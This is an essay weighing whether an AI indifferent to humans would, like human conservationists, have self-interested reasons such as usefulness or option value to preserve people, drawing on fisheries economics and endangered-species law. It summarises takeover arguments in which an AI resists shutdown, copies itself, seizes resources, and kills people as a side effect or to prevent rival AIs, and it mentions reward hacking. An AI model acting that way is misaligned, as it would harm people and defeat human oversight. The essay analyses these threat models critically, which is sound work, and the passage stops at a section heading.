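# Instrumental reasons to preserve other species, and whether an AI would have similar reasons to keep humans

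## Instrumental reasons and the argument from conservation

An instrumental reason to preserve a species is one based on what the species does for somebody else. Farmers protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and drug companies have an interest in plants whose chemistry nobody has studied. Conservationists often appeal to these reasons to persuade people who don't care about the species itself.

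The same reasons also come up in debates about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than any human at nearly every task, and some of them fear that it would kill everyone without malice. A common reply is that humans overpowered the other animals and still keep nature reserves, so perhaps a superintelligence would keep humans. The strength of this reply depends on why people keep other species and whether an AI with quite different goals would have the same reasons.

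### Three ways of valuing a species

Mountain gorillas have instrumental value for a guide who earns a living by taking visitors to see them. Instrumental value is value as a means to something else, so the gorillas would lose this value if visitors lost interest. Someone who thinks a gorilla's life matters whether or not anybody gains from it attributes to the gorilla final value, the value a thing has for its own sake.

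In economics, existence value is what people would pay for a species to exist even though they never expect to use or see it. A donor in Toronto who sends fifty dollars a year to a gorilla charity, with no plan to visit central Africa, is expressing existence value. The donor may believe that gorillas matter in themselves, or may just like knowing that they exist. Either way, the payment depends on an attitude to gorillas that the donor already has, and an agent without such an attitude would pay nothing.

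An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight of its own, for or against. It might still happen to want humans to exist, roughly as a collector wants a stamp, but its indifference is no reason to expect that. Any other reason it had to keep humans would be instrumental.

### Why indifference could be fatal

The fear of an indifferent AI begins with a claim about the means it would use to reach its goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to give the robot these aims, because they follow from the aim of winning at chess, which it can't do if it is switched off.

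Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental values because these would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unaltered, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be, so a very intelligent agent could have a very silly one. Together, the two theses imply that someone who doesn't know a superintelligence's final goals can still reasonably guess that it will want matter and energy.

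Bostrom thinks even an AI with a modest goal would seek extensive resources. Mature technology could turn generic matter and energy to almost any purpose, and self-replicating space probes would make it easy to keep gathering more. Even an AI that cared only about events on its home planet could use distant resources to compute better ways of running the planet, or to defend it. In his extreme case, an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using resources to check that there really are 32, as long as it had no better use for those resources. Bostrom allows that an agent without an easy way to expand may not find expansion worthwhile, and that an agent whose equally powerful rivals already hold everything within reach may have nowhere to expand to.

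Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this to human survival. On his argument an indifferent AI needs no reason to kill people. It needs only a use for the things that keep them alive. Living matter on Earth holds energy, and energy helps with nearly any project. A sceptic will say that the sun and the asteroids hold vastly more, so the AI would hardly bother with the biosphere. Soares's answer is that the AI does not have to choose. It can take both, and the biosphere is worth taking as long as it yields more energy than harvesting it uses up. Suppose that the AI leaves the biosphere alone anyway and encloses the sun in energy collectors: then the Earth freezes. (How much light it would have to let through is another matter, but an agent with no use for people has no motive to let any through.)

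Soares also gives a reason an AI might kill people deliberately, rather than as a side effect. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might threaten the first, and killing them may be easier than guarding against whatever they build next. He grants that an AI that cared about humans in the right way would not do this, but he doubts that anyone knows how to make one.

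### The objection and its two readings

The objection from conservation starts from the premise that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent. Elon Musk has used this premise as a warning. Axios, in *Elon Musk*, quotes him as saying that once one primate became much smarter than the rest, it pushed the others into a very small habitat, so that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. The other premise is that humans nonetheless pay to preserve some of the species they dominate. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a forum post, reports that 18.43 percent of the globe is in nature preserves, with a goal of 30 percent by 2030. Since humans spare some weaker species at their own expense even though they want many resources, dominance and the pursuit of resources do not by themselves imply extermination.

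That conclusion is correct, but it refutes only the claim that the strong always exterminate the weak, which Soares never makes. He claims that the strong use up what they have no reason to leave, as happened to most horses after cars replaced them.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez makes a more ambitious argument. Across the natural world, he argues, agents with conflicting goals mostly end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring one another. People do not hunt jellyfish to extinction, and they rarely think about plankton. Greater capability would make extermination easier for an AI, but it would also make avoidance and cooperation easier, so he sees no reason to expect a worse distribution of outcomes than nature already shows. The argument is weakened by the fact that capability also changes how useful a habitat is. People leave plankton alone partly because they have no better use for most of the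 open ocean. If Bostrom is right about mature technology, almost everything has a better use, and a species would no longer be safe just because it went unnoticed. Brennan-Marquez concedes that human indifference has already been very destructive for many rainforest species.

The objection therefore works only if some reason for preservation applies to AI as well as to people. One possible reason is that people value other species for their own sake, but an AI would have to share that value and apply it to humans. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the human wish to preserve nature as an accident of human psychology that an AI is unlikely to reproduce. The wish is also selective. People campaign for the panda, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little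 public attention, and many people would gladly be rid of malarial mosquitoes. An AI with a similarly selective wish might keep humans but change them, for example by removing loneliness or music. Researchers disagree about which values AI systems will end up with. Some think a little concern for people is quite likely, because developers train AI on human writing and reward it for acting kindly, and a little might be enough if sparing people takes few resources.

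The other reading is that preserving other species is useful whatever one's goals are. An indifferent AI could then discover this reason for itself, as it would discover that energy is useful, and preserving other species would be another convergent instrumental value. Only this reading addresses Soares's argument on its own terms, because it accepts his premise that the AI does not care about humans. How much human conservation actually rests on this reason is an empirical question.

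If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that happy, healthy, free people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. In chess, a human and an AI together play worse than the AI alone. Doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose worse than the AI does by itself. If diverse perspectives turned out to be useful, a superintelligence could design minds that were more varied than human ones and took fewer resources to run. These examples are fair, but they only concern people's usefulness as workers and advisers. They don't address other reasons to keep people, such as how another powerful agent would regard their destruction. A less efficient solution can also be worth keeping if it already exists, takes few resources to maintain, and would take many to replace with a better one.

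### A test for self-interested preservation

Writing the costs down makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. Self-interest keeps a population when

$$B - S > U + F + D$$

Here *B* is the benefit the population brings. *S* is what the best substitute would give, minus the resources needed to make it. A substitute is anything other than the living species, or living people, that supplies the same benefit. *U* is upkeep. *F* is forgone use, meaning what the land, energy or matter that the population occupies would have yielded if put to another purpose. *D* is the danger the population poses, measured as an expected loss. Removing a population also takes resources. Leaving it alone saves them, which is how the jellyfish survive, so *B* includes that saving.

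In these terms, Soares holds that for a superintelligence *S* is very close to *B*, while *F* and *D* are both above zero. If he is right about *S*, even tiny values of *F* and *D* are enough to decide against keeping humans, so pointing out that humans would take little to keep does not help. A defender of the instrumental reading has to find some benefit of keeping humans for which the substitutes are poor.

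Patel and Musk have a similar exchange in *Elon Musk*, a podcast interview from February 2026. Musk said that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humanity more interesting than a bunch of rocks. Patel objected that humans are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into, which is a claim about *S*. Musk answered that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, which makes *F* low, and would lose the information associated with humanity, which makes *B* high. This answers the objection only if the AI would replace humans with more copies of the same robot, and it could presumably build something more varied.

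A population can pass the test while most of its members remain unprotected, because each additional member usually adds less benefit as numbers grow. If a hundred bee colonies fully pollinate an orchard, another adds no benefit but still needs feeding. Self-interest therefore protects individuals only up to the number at which another would take more to keep than it gives back. It also guarantees little about their condition, since a captive or altered population may be just as useful as a free one, and it protects them only while they remain useful. Both limits appear in a comment on the forum post *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. The commenter, playing an AI with a pointless goal and no interest in people, said it would probably keep humans "in some form until and unless I know it's not helpful".

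Bostrom argues that an AI that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal will stop when it expects to achieve more by destroying the human species, and he thinks the change would be immediate. Technology tends to raise both *S* and *F*, so a population that passes today can fail later even if the stronger party feels the same way about it.

Honeybees currently pass this test. They pollinate crops and make honey, so *B* is large, and *S* is small because people have no cheap way to do the same work on the same scale. Keeping them requires hives, some feed and the beekeeper's time. The hives take up little land, and the danger is mostly stings. This reason to keep bees doesn't depend on anyone being fond of them. But it protects only roughly as many colonies as growers and honey buyers will pay for, in whatever condition suits the beekeeper. It doesn't protect a wild bee that pollinates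 nothing anyone sells, and it would stop protecting honeybees once a machine did the job for less.

Brennan-Marquez imagines an intelligentsia of bees in 10,000 BC writing anxious papers about the rise of humans. He argues that if the bees had understood pollination, they might have predicted that humans would one day have an incentive to look after them. He accepts that an AI might similarly "farm" people, and he doesn't regard that as a catastrophe. The parable depends on bees offering something that humans find hard to replace. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at nearly everything, presumably including building substitutes, so it might find what humans offer easier to replace.

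### If advanced AI has no single goal

Bostrom's and Soares's arguments are easiest to state for an AI that optimises for one goal, scoring every option on a single scale and taking the best. Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects that picture and argues that organisms never had one overriding goal. Evolution gave them many partly independent ways of telling good from bad, such as pain, fear, the taste of bitterness and (in humans) social norms, and these keep one another in check. Large language models learn from human text and absorb human values along with knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory will not suggest feeding people into the machinery, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. On his account, such systems take their goals from their users and have no drive of their own to survive or accumulate.

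Heylighen also argues that a strict single-goal optimiser could not work, because an agent that tried to list every possible obstacle to making paperclips would never finish. Even a game of chess, with about thirty possible moves at each of sixty turns, allows some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

This last argument proves too much, because it would also apply to chess programs. They do not examine all those sequences either, yet they aim only to win and beat the best human players. An agent can pursue a single goal by approximate methods, and it can work out that more energy would help without listing every obstacle. The argument from absorbed values is stronger, but it best fits systems that mainly continue human text, and Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which AI agents that learn by trial and error exploit loopholes in their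 score and miss what the designers intended.

If he is nonetheless right, Soares's argument can no longer assume an indifferent AI. The analogy with conservation would then depend on shared values. An AI that had absorbed human values would also have absorbed the human concern for other species, including its gaps, and people would have to hope that they did not fall into one of them. The claim that preservation is useful whatever one's goals are would also be weakened, because it gets its generality from instrumental convergence. Anyone who rejects convergence gives up the expectation that almost any AI would find reasons to keep people, as well as the expectation that almost any AI would find reasons to destroy them. The test would still apply, but only case by case, to a particular system with its own mix of aims and to whoever sets its tasks.

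## How far self-interest protects species

Honeybees are safe for now because keeping them pays. One might expect the same of any animal that people hunt or fish for profit, as long as somebody owns it. Fleets that share a fishing ground tend to overfish it, because a crew that leaves fish in the water mostly leaves them for other crews. A sole owner doesn't have this problem. In a 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery, the economists Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a sole owner would never fish a stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, however little the owner cared about the future.

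Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed that even the sole owner of a fishery can profit most by fishing a species to extinction, if the species reproduces slowly compared with the return on other investments. This matters for the comparison with AI because a single dominant AI would be more like a sole owner than like one of many competing fishers.

### When it pays to kill the last animal

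Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, treated an animal population as an investment that competes with other investments. Suppose a stock of fish is worth 100 and grows by 3 percent a year. The owner can catch the growth, worth 3, every year indefinitely. If the owner instead catches and sells all the fish and invests the 100 at 5 percent, the income is 5 a year. Left to grow for twenty years, the fish would be worth about 181 and the invested money about 265. In the terms of the earlier test, the money tied up in living animals is part of their forgone use.

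The example assumes that the price holds up when the whole stock goes on sale, and that the last fish is as easy to catch as the first. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, give the more general rule. Let *x* be the size of the stock, *G(x)* its yearly growth, *p* the price of an animal and *c(x)* the cost of catching one. Let *δ* be the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the owner marks down future income, which for a profit-seeker is roughly the return on other investments. The owner does best to hold the stock at the size where

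$$G'(x) + \frac{-c'(x)\,G(x)}{p - c(x)} = \delta$$

The left side is the yearly return on leaving one more animal alive. The first term is how much that animal adds to the population's growth, and the second is the saving on hunting costs, since animals are easier to find when there are more of them.

Biologists often assume that a population grows fastest in percentage terms when it is small, and more slowly as it fills its habitat. In symbols, *G(x) = rx(1 − x/K)*, where *r* is the highest growth rate the species can manage and *K* is the number its habitat can support. If hunting costs don't depend on the size of the stock, the second term drops out and the best stock is

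$$x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{r}\right)$$

With a discount rate of 5 percent, the owner of a species that can grow by 10 percent a year keeps a quarter of *K*. If the species can grow by only 6 percent, the owner keeps a twelfth. At 5 percent or less the owner keeps none, if the last animals are still worth catching. An owner who didn't discount the future would keep half of *K*. So even where self-interest saves a species, it may save only a small fraction of the natural population.

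Extinction requires a higher discount rate if animals become harder to catch as they become scarce. Clark's condition for this case is that *δ* is more than twice *r* and the last animal still sells for more than it costs to catch. The factor of two comes from the two terms in the general rule. Growth adds at most *r* to the yearly return, and the saving on costs adds at most another *r*, as long as the cost curve has the usual shape, steep when animals are rare and flatter when they are common. If *δ* is above 2*r*, a living stock of any size therefore returns less than other investments.

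### The blue whale

In *Economics and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, Hanemann (1988) says discounting is the most important reason economists give for why it might be rational to deplete a natural resource. In the same volume, the biologist David Ehrenfeld gives the example of Clark's work on blue whales. Clark asked whether Japanese whalers should leave the species alone until it had recovered enough to support a yearly catch. He found that it would be more profitable to kill every remaining blue whale as fast as possible and invest the money in growing industries. Clark wasn't recommending this, but Ehrenfeld takes the result as a warning to conservationists who rely on economic arguments.

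Whales breed slowly enough for Clark's condition to be realistic. *The Impact of Whaling on the Ocean Carbon Cycle* uses 3 percent a year as a cautious figure for the growth of whale populations by weight, and also tries values from 1 to 10 percent. At 3 percent, the condition holds for any owner who can earn more than 6 percent a year elsewhere, if the last whales are still profitable to catch. At 5 percent, the owner would need to earn more than 10 percent.

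Cherfas, a science journalist, summarizes Clark's point as money multiplying faster than whales. He concludes that the disasters of whaling history, such as building far too many ships, were rational responses to the profit motive. That may be true, but the history is weak evidence for Clark's mechanism, because nobody owned the whales and competition between fleets would have emptied the oceans of whales even if they had bred much faster.

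### Costs and prices

The cost of hunting often saves the last animals. In the simplest fishery model, the cost of catching an animal rises without limit as the stock approaches zero, so catching the last one is never profitable. Fish that swim in dense schools get much less protection, because a boat that finds a school can fill its nets even when few schools remain. Whales are scattered and expensive to chase. *Economics and the Resumption of Commercial Whaling* models the minke whales of the Northeast Atlantic and finds that, at some plausible prices and costs, the best policy is not to hunt at all, which leaves about 82,000 adults. *Saving the whales* (2004) finds that, under assumptions common in fisheries models, a policy aimed only at profit could have raised Dutch whalers' incomes and saved the bowhead whales they wiped out in the eastern Arctic.

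Technology can remove the protection a species gets from being expensive to catch. Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, mention the telegraph, which hunters used to learn where to find passenger pigeons.

The effect of a higher price depends on whether people expect it to keep rising. If the price of whale oil doubles and then stays there, the last whales are more likely to be worth hunting. If the owner expects the price to keep rising, a living whale gains value even without breeding. In the fish stock example, a price that rose by 3 percent a year would raise the total return to about 6 percent, so the owner would wait until they no longer expected further rises.

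In practice, new demand has often been disastrous for species. Taylor and Weder describe how American buffalo, already declining from habitat loss, collapsed after an innovation in tanning created a market for their raw hides. Rising incomes in Asia threaten sharks by increasing demand for shark fin soup. As one shark species runs out, buyers turn to those that remain, so the total catch can stay high while species disappear one after another.

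### How often the conditions hold

Economists have disputed whether Clark's result matters in practice. Grafton and colleagues claimed in *Science* in 2007 that in real fisheries the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the biggest catch, so that even high discount rates pose no threat of extinction. Whether this is true depends on how catches respond to effort and abundance. Clark considered catches proportional to *E<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>*, where *E* is fishing effort and *x* is abundance. He showed that extinction is never the best policy if *α* + *β* is more than 1, but that some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it the best policy if *α* + *β* is 1 or less. Grafton's own estimates for one of the disputed fisheries added up to 1. This account comes from Munro and Sumaila, and isn't neutral because Munro was Clark's co-author. But the mathematical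 result doesn't depend on who reports it, and it means that the answer varies from one fishery to another.

Whether an owner profits from preserving a species also depends on how many animals there are to begin with. The same owner might keep a herd of 50,000 but kill off a herd of 50. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper and colleagues (1979) considered owners whose benefit isn't proportional to the harvest. They found that an interest rate above the species' growth potential leads to extinction only if the initial stock is small. But many populations can't recover once they fall below some minimum. For these, Cropper (1988) shows in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that extinction is the most profitable course at any discount rate if the stock is small enough.

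### Extinction by conversion

The owner in Clark's model wants the animals, but most threatened species on land are worth little as merchandise and disappear because somebody wants the place where they live. Timothy Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, argued that Clark's model leaves this out. A land species needs territory and often wardens, and people will provide these only if the species brings in as much money as a rival use, such as cattle or wheat. Swanson thought this partly explained even the slaughter of African elephants for ivory, because governments that expected little return from elephants spent little on guarding them.

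A patient owner prefers a permanent yearly catch to a single large sale. This protects a species from Clark's kind of extinction but not from the conversion of its habitat, because the rival use also earns money every year. If a forest earns 3 a year and a soya field on the same land would earn 5, an owner who discounts the future at 5 percent values the forest at 60 today and the field at 100. At 1 percent the values are 300 and 500, so the field is still worth two-thirds more than the forest.

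A patient owner can even clear a forest that an impatient one would leave standing, because clearing costs money at the start and the extra income comes later. If clearing costs 50 and raises income by 2 a year, an owner who discounts at 5 percent values the extra income at only 40 today and keeps the forest. At 1 percent, the extra income is worth 200, and the owner clears the land.

The danger Soares describes is mostly conversion, since his AI has a use for the resources people depend on but not for people themselves. An AI that planned over millions of years would have no reason to deplete a useful population for a quick gain. But it would be more willing than any human government to accept a large initial loss to put the Earth to a more productive use.

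The conservation record fits this picture fairly well, since much protected land has few other uses. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, compared protected and unprotected land in 147 countries and found that protected land tended to be higher, steeper and further from roads and cities. The share of the globe in nature reserves therefore overstates what people have given up for other species.

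Converting habitat also makes hunting more dangerous to a species. In Taylor and Weder's model, losing habitat lowers a species' maximum growth rate, *r* in Clark's condition. A population that has lost half its range may not survive a harvest it once withstood easily.

### What governments spend money on

Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, studied what predicts how much US federal and state agencies spend on each endangered species. They compared "scientific" characteristics, such as a species' risk of extinction and how few close relatives it has, with "visceral" ones, such as its size and whether people regard it as a higher form of life. The visceral characteristics predicted spending better. Larger animals received more money. Species at greater risk of extinction received less, other things equal, the opposite of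 what official priorities would suggest. Roughly half the money went to ten species, among them the bald eagle, the grizzly bear and the Florida panther.

Metrick and Weitzman didn't measure usefulness directly, so their results can't rule out that it plays some part. Tourists pay to see grizzly bears, for instance. But pleasure in seeing large animals is a human taste, and an AI without it would get nothing from the bears.

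More recent figures give more support to the idea that self-interest protects species. In an Associated Press analysis of spending in 2020, fish received about two thirds of the money, most of it for Pacific salmon and steelhead trout. Plants, which make up more than half of the listed species, received about 2 percent. Salmon are a valuable catch, but they also migrate through dammed rivers, and the law requires dam operators to spend heavily on getting fish past the dams. Some of this money is therefore a cost of keeping the dams running, so not all of it reflects what salmon are worth to people.

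### The law against economic interest

In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, was close to finishing the Tellico Dam when opponents sued to save the snail darter, a fish about three inches long that lived in the river. Nobody ate or sold snail darters. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the US Supreme Court stopped the dam even though Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. The majority held that Congress had passed the Endangered Species Act of 1973 to halt extinctions "whatever the cost".

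The Act gives reasons that sound more self-interested. Its opening section states that threatened species have aesthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational and scientific value to the nation. But the Act doesn't require anyone to show that a particular species has such value before protecting it, which is how it came to protect the snail darter. A general rule like this could still be self-interested if nobody can predict which species will be useful.

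Congress amended the Act the same year to create the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials that can exempt a project from the law. Journalists call it the God Squad. As The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* recounts, the committee refused an exemption for the Tennessee dam but allowed a dam in Wyoming. Its members thought the Tellico Dam wasn't worth finishing even with most of the money already spent, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits came out on the side of the fish. Congress then overrode the Act in a spending bill, and the Authority completed the dam in 1979. (The snail darter survived, because biologists moved some to another river and later found others elsewhere.)

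The committee next granted an exemption in 1992, for logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl in Oregon. On March 31, 2026, it voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) calls this the broadest exemption in the law's history, and Greene (2026) notes that it was only the third in almost fifty years.

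The species most at risk from the exemption is Rice's whale, of which about 51 remained at the government's last count, in 2022. In 2025, government biologists found that oil and gas activities could jeopardise its survival without precautions, including measures to keep ships from hitting the whales. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes this as the first exemption on grounds of national security. The Act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for that reason. The Secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt production in the Gulf. Brown (2026) reports in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* that he did so while the United States was at war with Iran.

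Officials therefore weighed a very small whale population against a very large economic interest. A Justice Department official quoted in RTTNews' *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) put that interest at 15 percent of the nation's oil. However, the companies had been producing oil while following the precautions, and Hegseth's complaint was mainly about litigation and the uncertainty it caused. A species' legal protection is weak if people will remove it even when they could have had nearly all the oil anyway.

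Lawsuits have not restored it. According to the law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (December 2026), a federal district court dismissed three challenges by environmental groups because only appeals courts can hear them. The remaining appeal comes from oil and gas interests, who dispute whether the committee can attach conditions to an exemption. The court has set the argument for January 6, 2027.

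Three exemptions in half a century is still a small number, and Taylor and Weder report that extinction rates have fallen in many rich countries since they passed such laws. These laws seem to protect many species that no landowner or company would have kept for profit. They work because voters and courts can make the powerful obey them, and a superintelligence might face no comparable constraint.

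### Stated reasons and actual motives

To learn why people support conservation, economists could ask them directly, but they more often ask how much people would pay to protect a species, a method called contingent valuation. In another chapter of the 1988 volume, the philosopher Bryan Norton says that people name surprisingly high sums for existence value alone. Much public support therefore seems to have nothing to do with usefulness.

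But the sums don't behave like prices. Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who wanted the birds for a practical purpose should pay much more for the largest number, and so should someone who valued each bird's life for its own sake. The respondents may simply have been expressing approval of a good cause. (Exxon funded the study while it faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and other economists have found answers that do rise with the number of animals.)

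Guilt seems to matter too. Bulte and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Varying the Causes of Environmental Problems on Stated WTP Values*, asked Dutch respondents about paying to protect seals. People offered more when told that human activity caused the threat than when told that a natural virus did. A seal is equally useful in both cases, so usefulness can't explain the difference.

All of these answers concern hypothetical payments, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do. Hanemann also points out that people's preferences seem to depend on the kind of choice a researcher offers them. People can also understate or overstate their self-interest when they explain why they want to protect species. Someone who enjoys birdwatching may prefer to talk about the rights of birds. Ehrenfeld thinks conservationists often talk about economic benefits because they fear that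 nobody will listen otherwise. If he is right, the large number of self-interested arguments for conservation is poor evidence that self-interest drives it.

### How much self-interest explains

Self-interest explains why people keep farm animals and much of how they manage forests, fisheries and game. It explains much less of the effort to protect rare species. Ehrenfeld observes that the species closest to extinction are usually the ones whose loss would affect the rest of nature least, because so few of them are left. If the California condor disappeared, he wrote, the redwoods wouldn't wither and the state's tourist industry wouldn't suffer. Yet in the 1980s conservationists caught every remaining wild condor to breed them in captivity, and later released their descendants.

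Arguably, this understates self-interest. In *Markets and Biodiversity*, Heal (1995) describes biodiversity as a public good, which everyone gets if anyone provides it. A farmer who clears a wood bears only a tiny part of the loss, so people may well conserve less than their shared interest would justify. Heal adds that ordinary discounting gives too little weight to benefits more than 25 years away. A patient AI that controlled everything would have neither problem, and it might find self-interested reasons to preserve things that people carelessly destroy.

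That argument applies only to populations that bring a benefit, and Heal accepts that instrumental value would vanish if people found synthetic substitutes, though he considers this unlikely. The argument doesn't explain why people protected the condor or the snail darter. They did so mainly because they cared about these species, or because they had passed a law that didn't require a species to be useful. These cases are also the most similar to the one that worries Soares. Most efforts to save endangered species are therefore weak evidence that an indifferent AI would keep humans. The self-interested case is stronger for a species whose uses nobody knows yet, because extinction would prevent people from discovering those uses.

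## Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open when the future worth of a thing is uncertain. Suppose a company wants to log a forest where a beetle lives that no biologist has studied. Nobody can name a use for the beetle now, but somebody might find one in twenty years if it isn't extinct by then. An AI indifferent to people could have the same reason to keep them, since the reason requires only that the AI have a goal and some doubt about what will serve it.

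### Parks, geysers and irreversible decisions

The economist Burton Weisbrod described option value in 1964, using the example of a park whose ticket sales don't cover its costs. Some people who have never visited might want to one day, and would pay something to keep that possibility. The owner has no practical way to charge them, and so may close a park that is worth keeping. Closure matters most if reopening would be expensive. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) credits Weisbrod with the point that option value can count even when a loss isn't strictly irreversible, if restoration would take too much money or time.

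John Krutilla had already applied the idea to wild land in 1967. He added that technology produces more manufactured goods every decade but doesn't produce canyons or species, so wild nature should become more valuable compared with other goods. Fisher and Krutilla illustrate the problem with the geysers at Yellowstone. Congress protects them, and if the country ever needed their heat to generate electricity, Congress could repeal the protection. If power companies drew off the hot water first, the pressure underground would fall and the geysers would stop, and no later law could restart them.

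In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed mathematically that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits is biased towards an irreversible step if the decision-maker will know more later.

### Disliking risk and expecting to learn

Economists use "option value" in several senses. Weisbrod's version came to mean a kind of insurance premium. Suppose someone has an even chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and the visit would be worth $40 to her, so the park is worth $20 to her on average. She might pay $24 for guaranteed entry if she would visit only in a year when she was too poor to go abroad, because $40 matters most to her then. The extra $4 is her option value. Someone who would visit only after a good bonus might pay less than $20, because she would also be paying in lean years for a visit she wouldn't make.

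The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that this premium can be positive or negative and arises for people who dislike risk. An AI that only maximised the expected number of paperclips wouldn't dislike risk in this sense, so it would have no such premium.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified quasi-option value, which is the value of what a decision-maker will learn later, given that they don't take an irreversible step now. Someone who doesn't mind risk has as much reason to count it as anyone else.

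For example, suppose converting a habitat to farmland yields 2 now and 8 later. A species that lives there has a 1 in 10 chance of turning out to be worth 60, and is otherwise worth nothing. If people leave the habitat alone for now, they will learn the species' value in time to decide about the later period. Whether they should convert the habitat now depends on how much of this they take into account.

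| The decision-maker | Convert now | Preserve for now |
|---|---|---|
| must choose now, for good | 10 | 6 |
| can convert later, but will learn nothing | 10 | 8 |
| can convert later, after learning what the species is worth | 10 | 13.2 |

Someone who had to choose once and for all would convert, since a tenth of 60 is only 6. Someone who could wait, but expected to learn nothing, would convert the habitat sooner or later, and might as well start now. With learning, waiting wins. One time in ten people keep a species worth 60, and the other nine times they convert the habitat and collect the 8:

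$$0.1 \times 60 + 0.9 \times 8 = 13.2$$

The quasi-option value is 13.2 − 8 = 5.2, the amount that learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, defined another option value in 1994 as the best a decision-maker can do when waiting and learning are possible, minus the best they can do when the choice is now or never. Here that is 13.2 − 10 = 3.2. It is smaller than the quasi-option value because waiting gains 5.2 from learning but gives up the 2 that the farmland would have yielded at once.

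Anthony Fisher argued in 2000 that these two values were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they differ. Traeger's working paper *What's the Option?* (2013), published a year later as *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the general relation between them and explains how to use the quasi-option value in a decision. In the example, converting is better by 10 − 6 = 4 on the ordinary calculation. This has to be compared with the quasi-option value of 5.2 plus the value of merely being able to convert later, which is 8 − 6 = 2. The total of 7.2 is more than 4, so people should wait. (The yield lost by waiting is also 2, but this is a coincidence.) The Dixit–Pindyck value is simpler to use, because people should wait whenever it is above zero.

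The terms are easy to mix up. The formula at the end of the OECD's chapter compares waiting with the better of the two immediate choices. In this example it gives 3.2, and the OECD calls that the quasi-option value.

### What makes waiting worthwhile

If the species turns out to be valuable, waiting gains 60 instead of 8. Waiting gives up 2, so it is the better choice if the chance that the species is valuable is more than 2 in 52, or about 4 percent.

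Waiting is also more valuable when the species' worth is very uncertain. A 1 in 100 chance of 600 has the same average as a 1 in 10 chance of 60, but it raises the value of waiting to 13.9. An even chance of 12 also has the same average, but makes waiting worth exactly 10, no better than converting. People benefit from a wider spread because they can keep a good result and discard a bad one.

*Optimal management of biodiversity preservation*, a 2024 conference paper, finds the same pattern in a model of a farmer who grows the more valuable of two species and may keep the other in reserve. The more unpredictable their values, the more often it pays to keep both. Lower upkeep has the same effect. In one version, the farmer drops the second species in about half of cases when its upkeep is 50 percent of its value, but in only about a third when upkeep is 30 percent.

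In that model, caution can also lead to less preservation. A farmer who distrusts the probabilities themselves and leans towards the worst case gives up the less valuable species sooner. Suppose people in the habitat example think the chance is between 3 and 17 percent. If they act on the lowest figure, waiting is worth only about 9.6, and they convert. They might not convert if they were equally suspicious of the forecasts for the farmland.

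There are few estimates of quasi-option value, so its practical importance is uncertain. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justifies keeping more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than other factors, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world and how fast forests become more valuable as they grow scarce.

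The same reasoning can favour delaying conservation, because people can't always recover the money they spend on it. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about paying for cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. According to the OECD, committing immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more carried a cost to them equal to more than three quarters of what they would pay on average.

### Maier's objection

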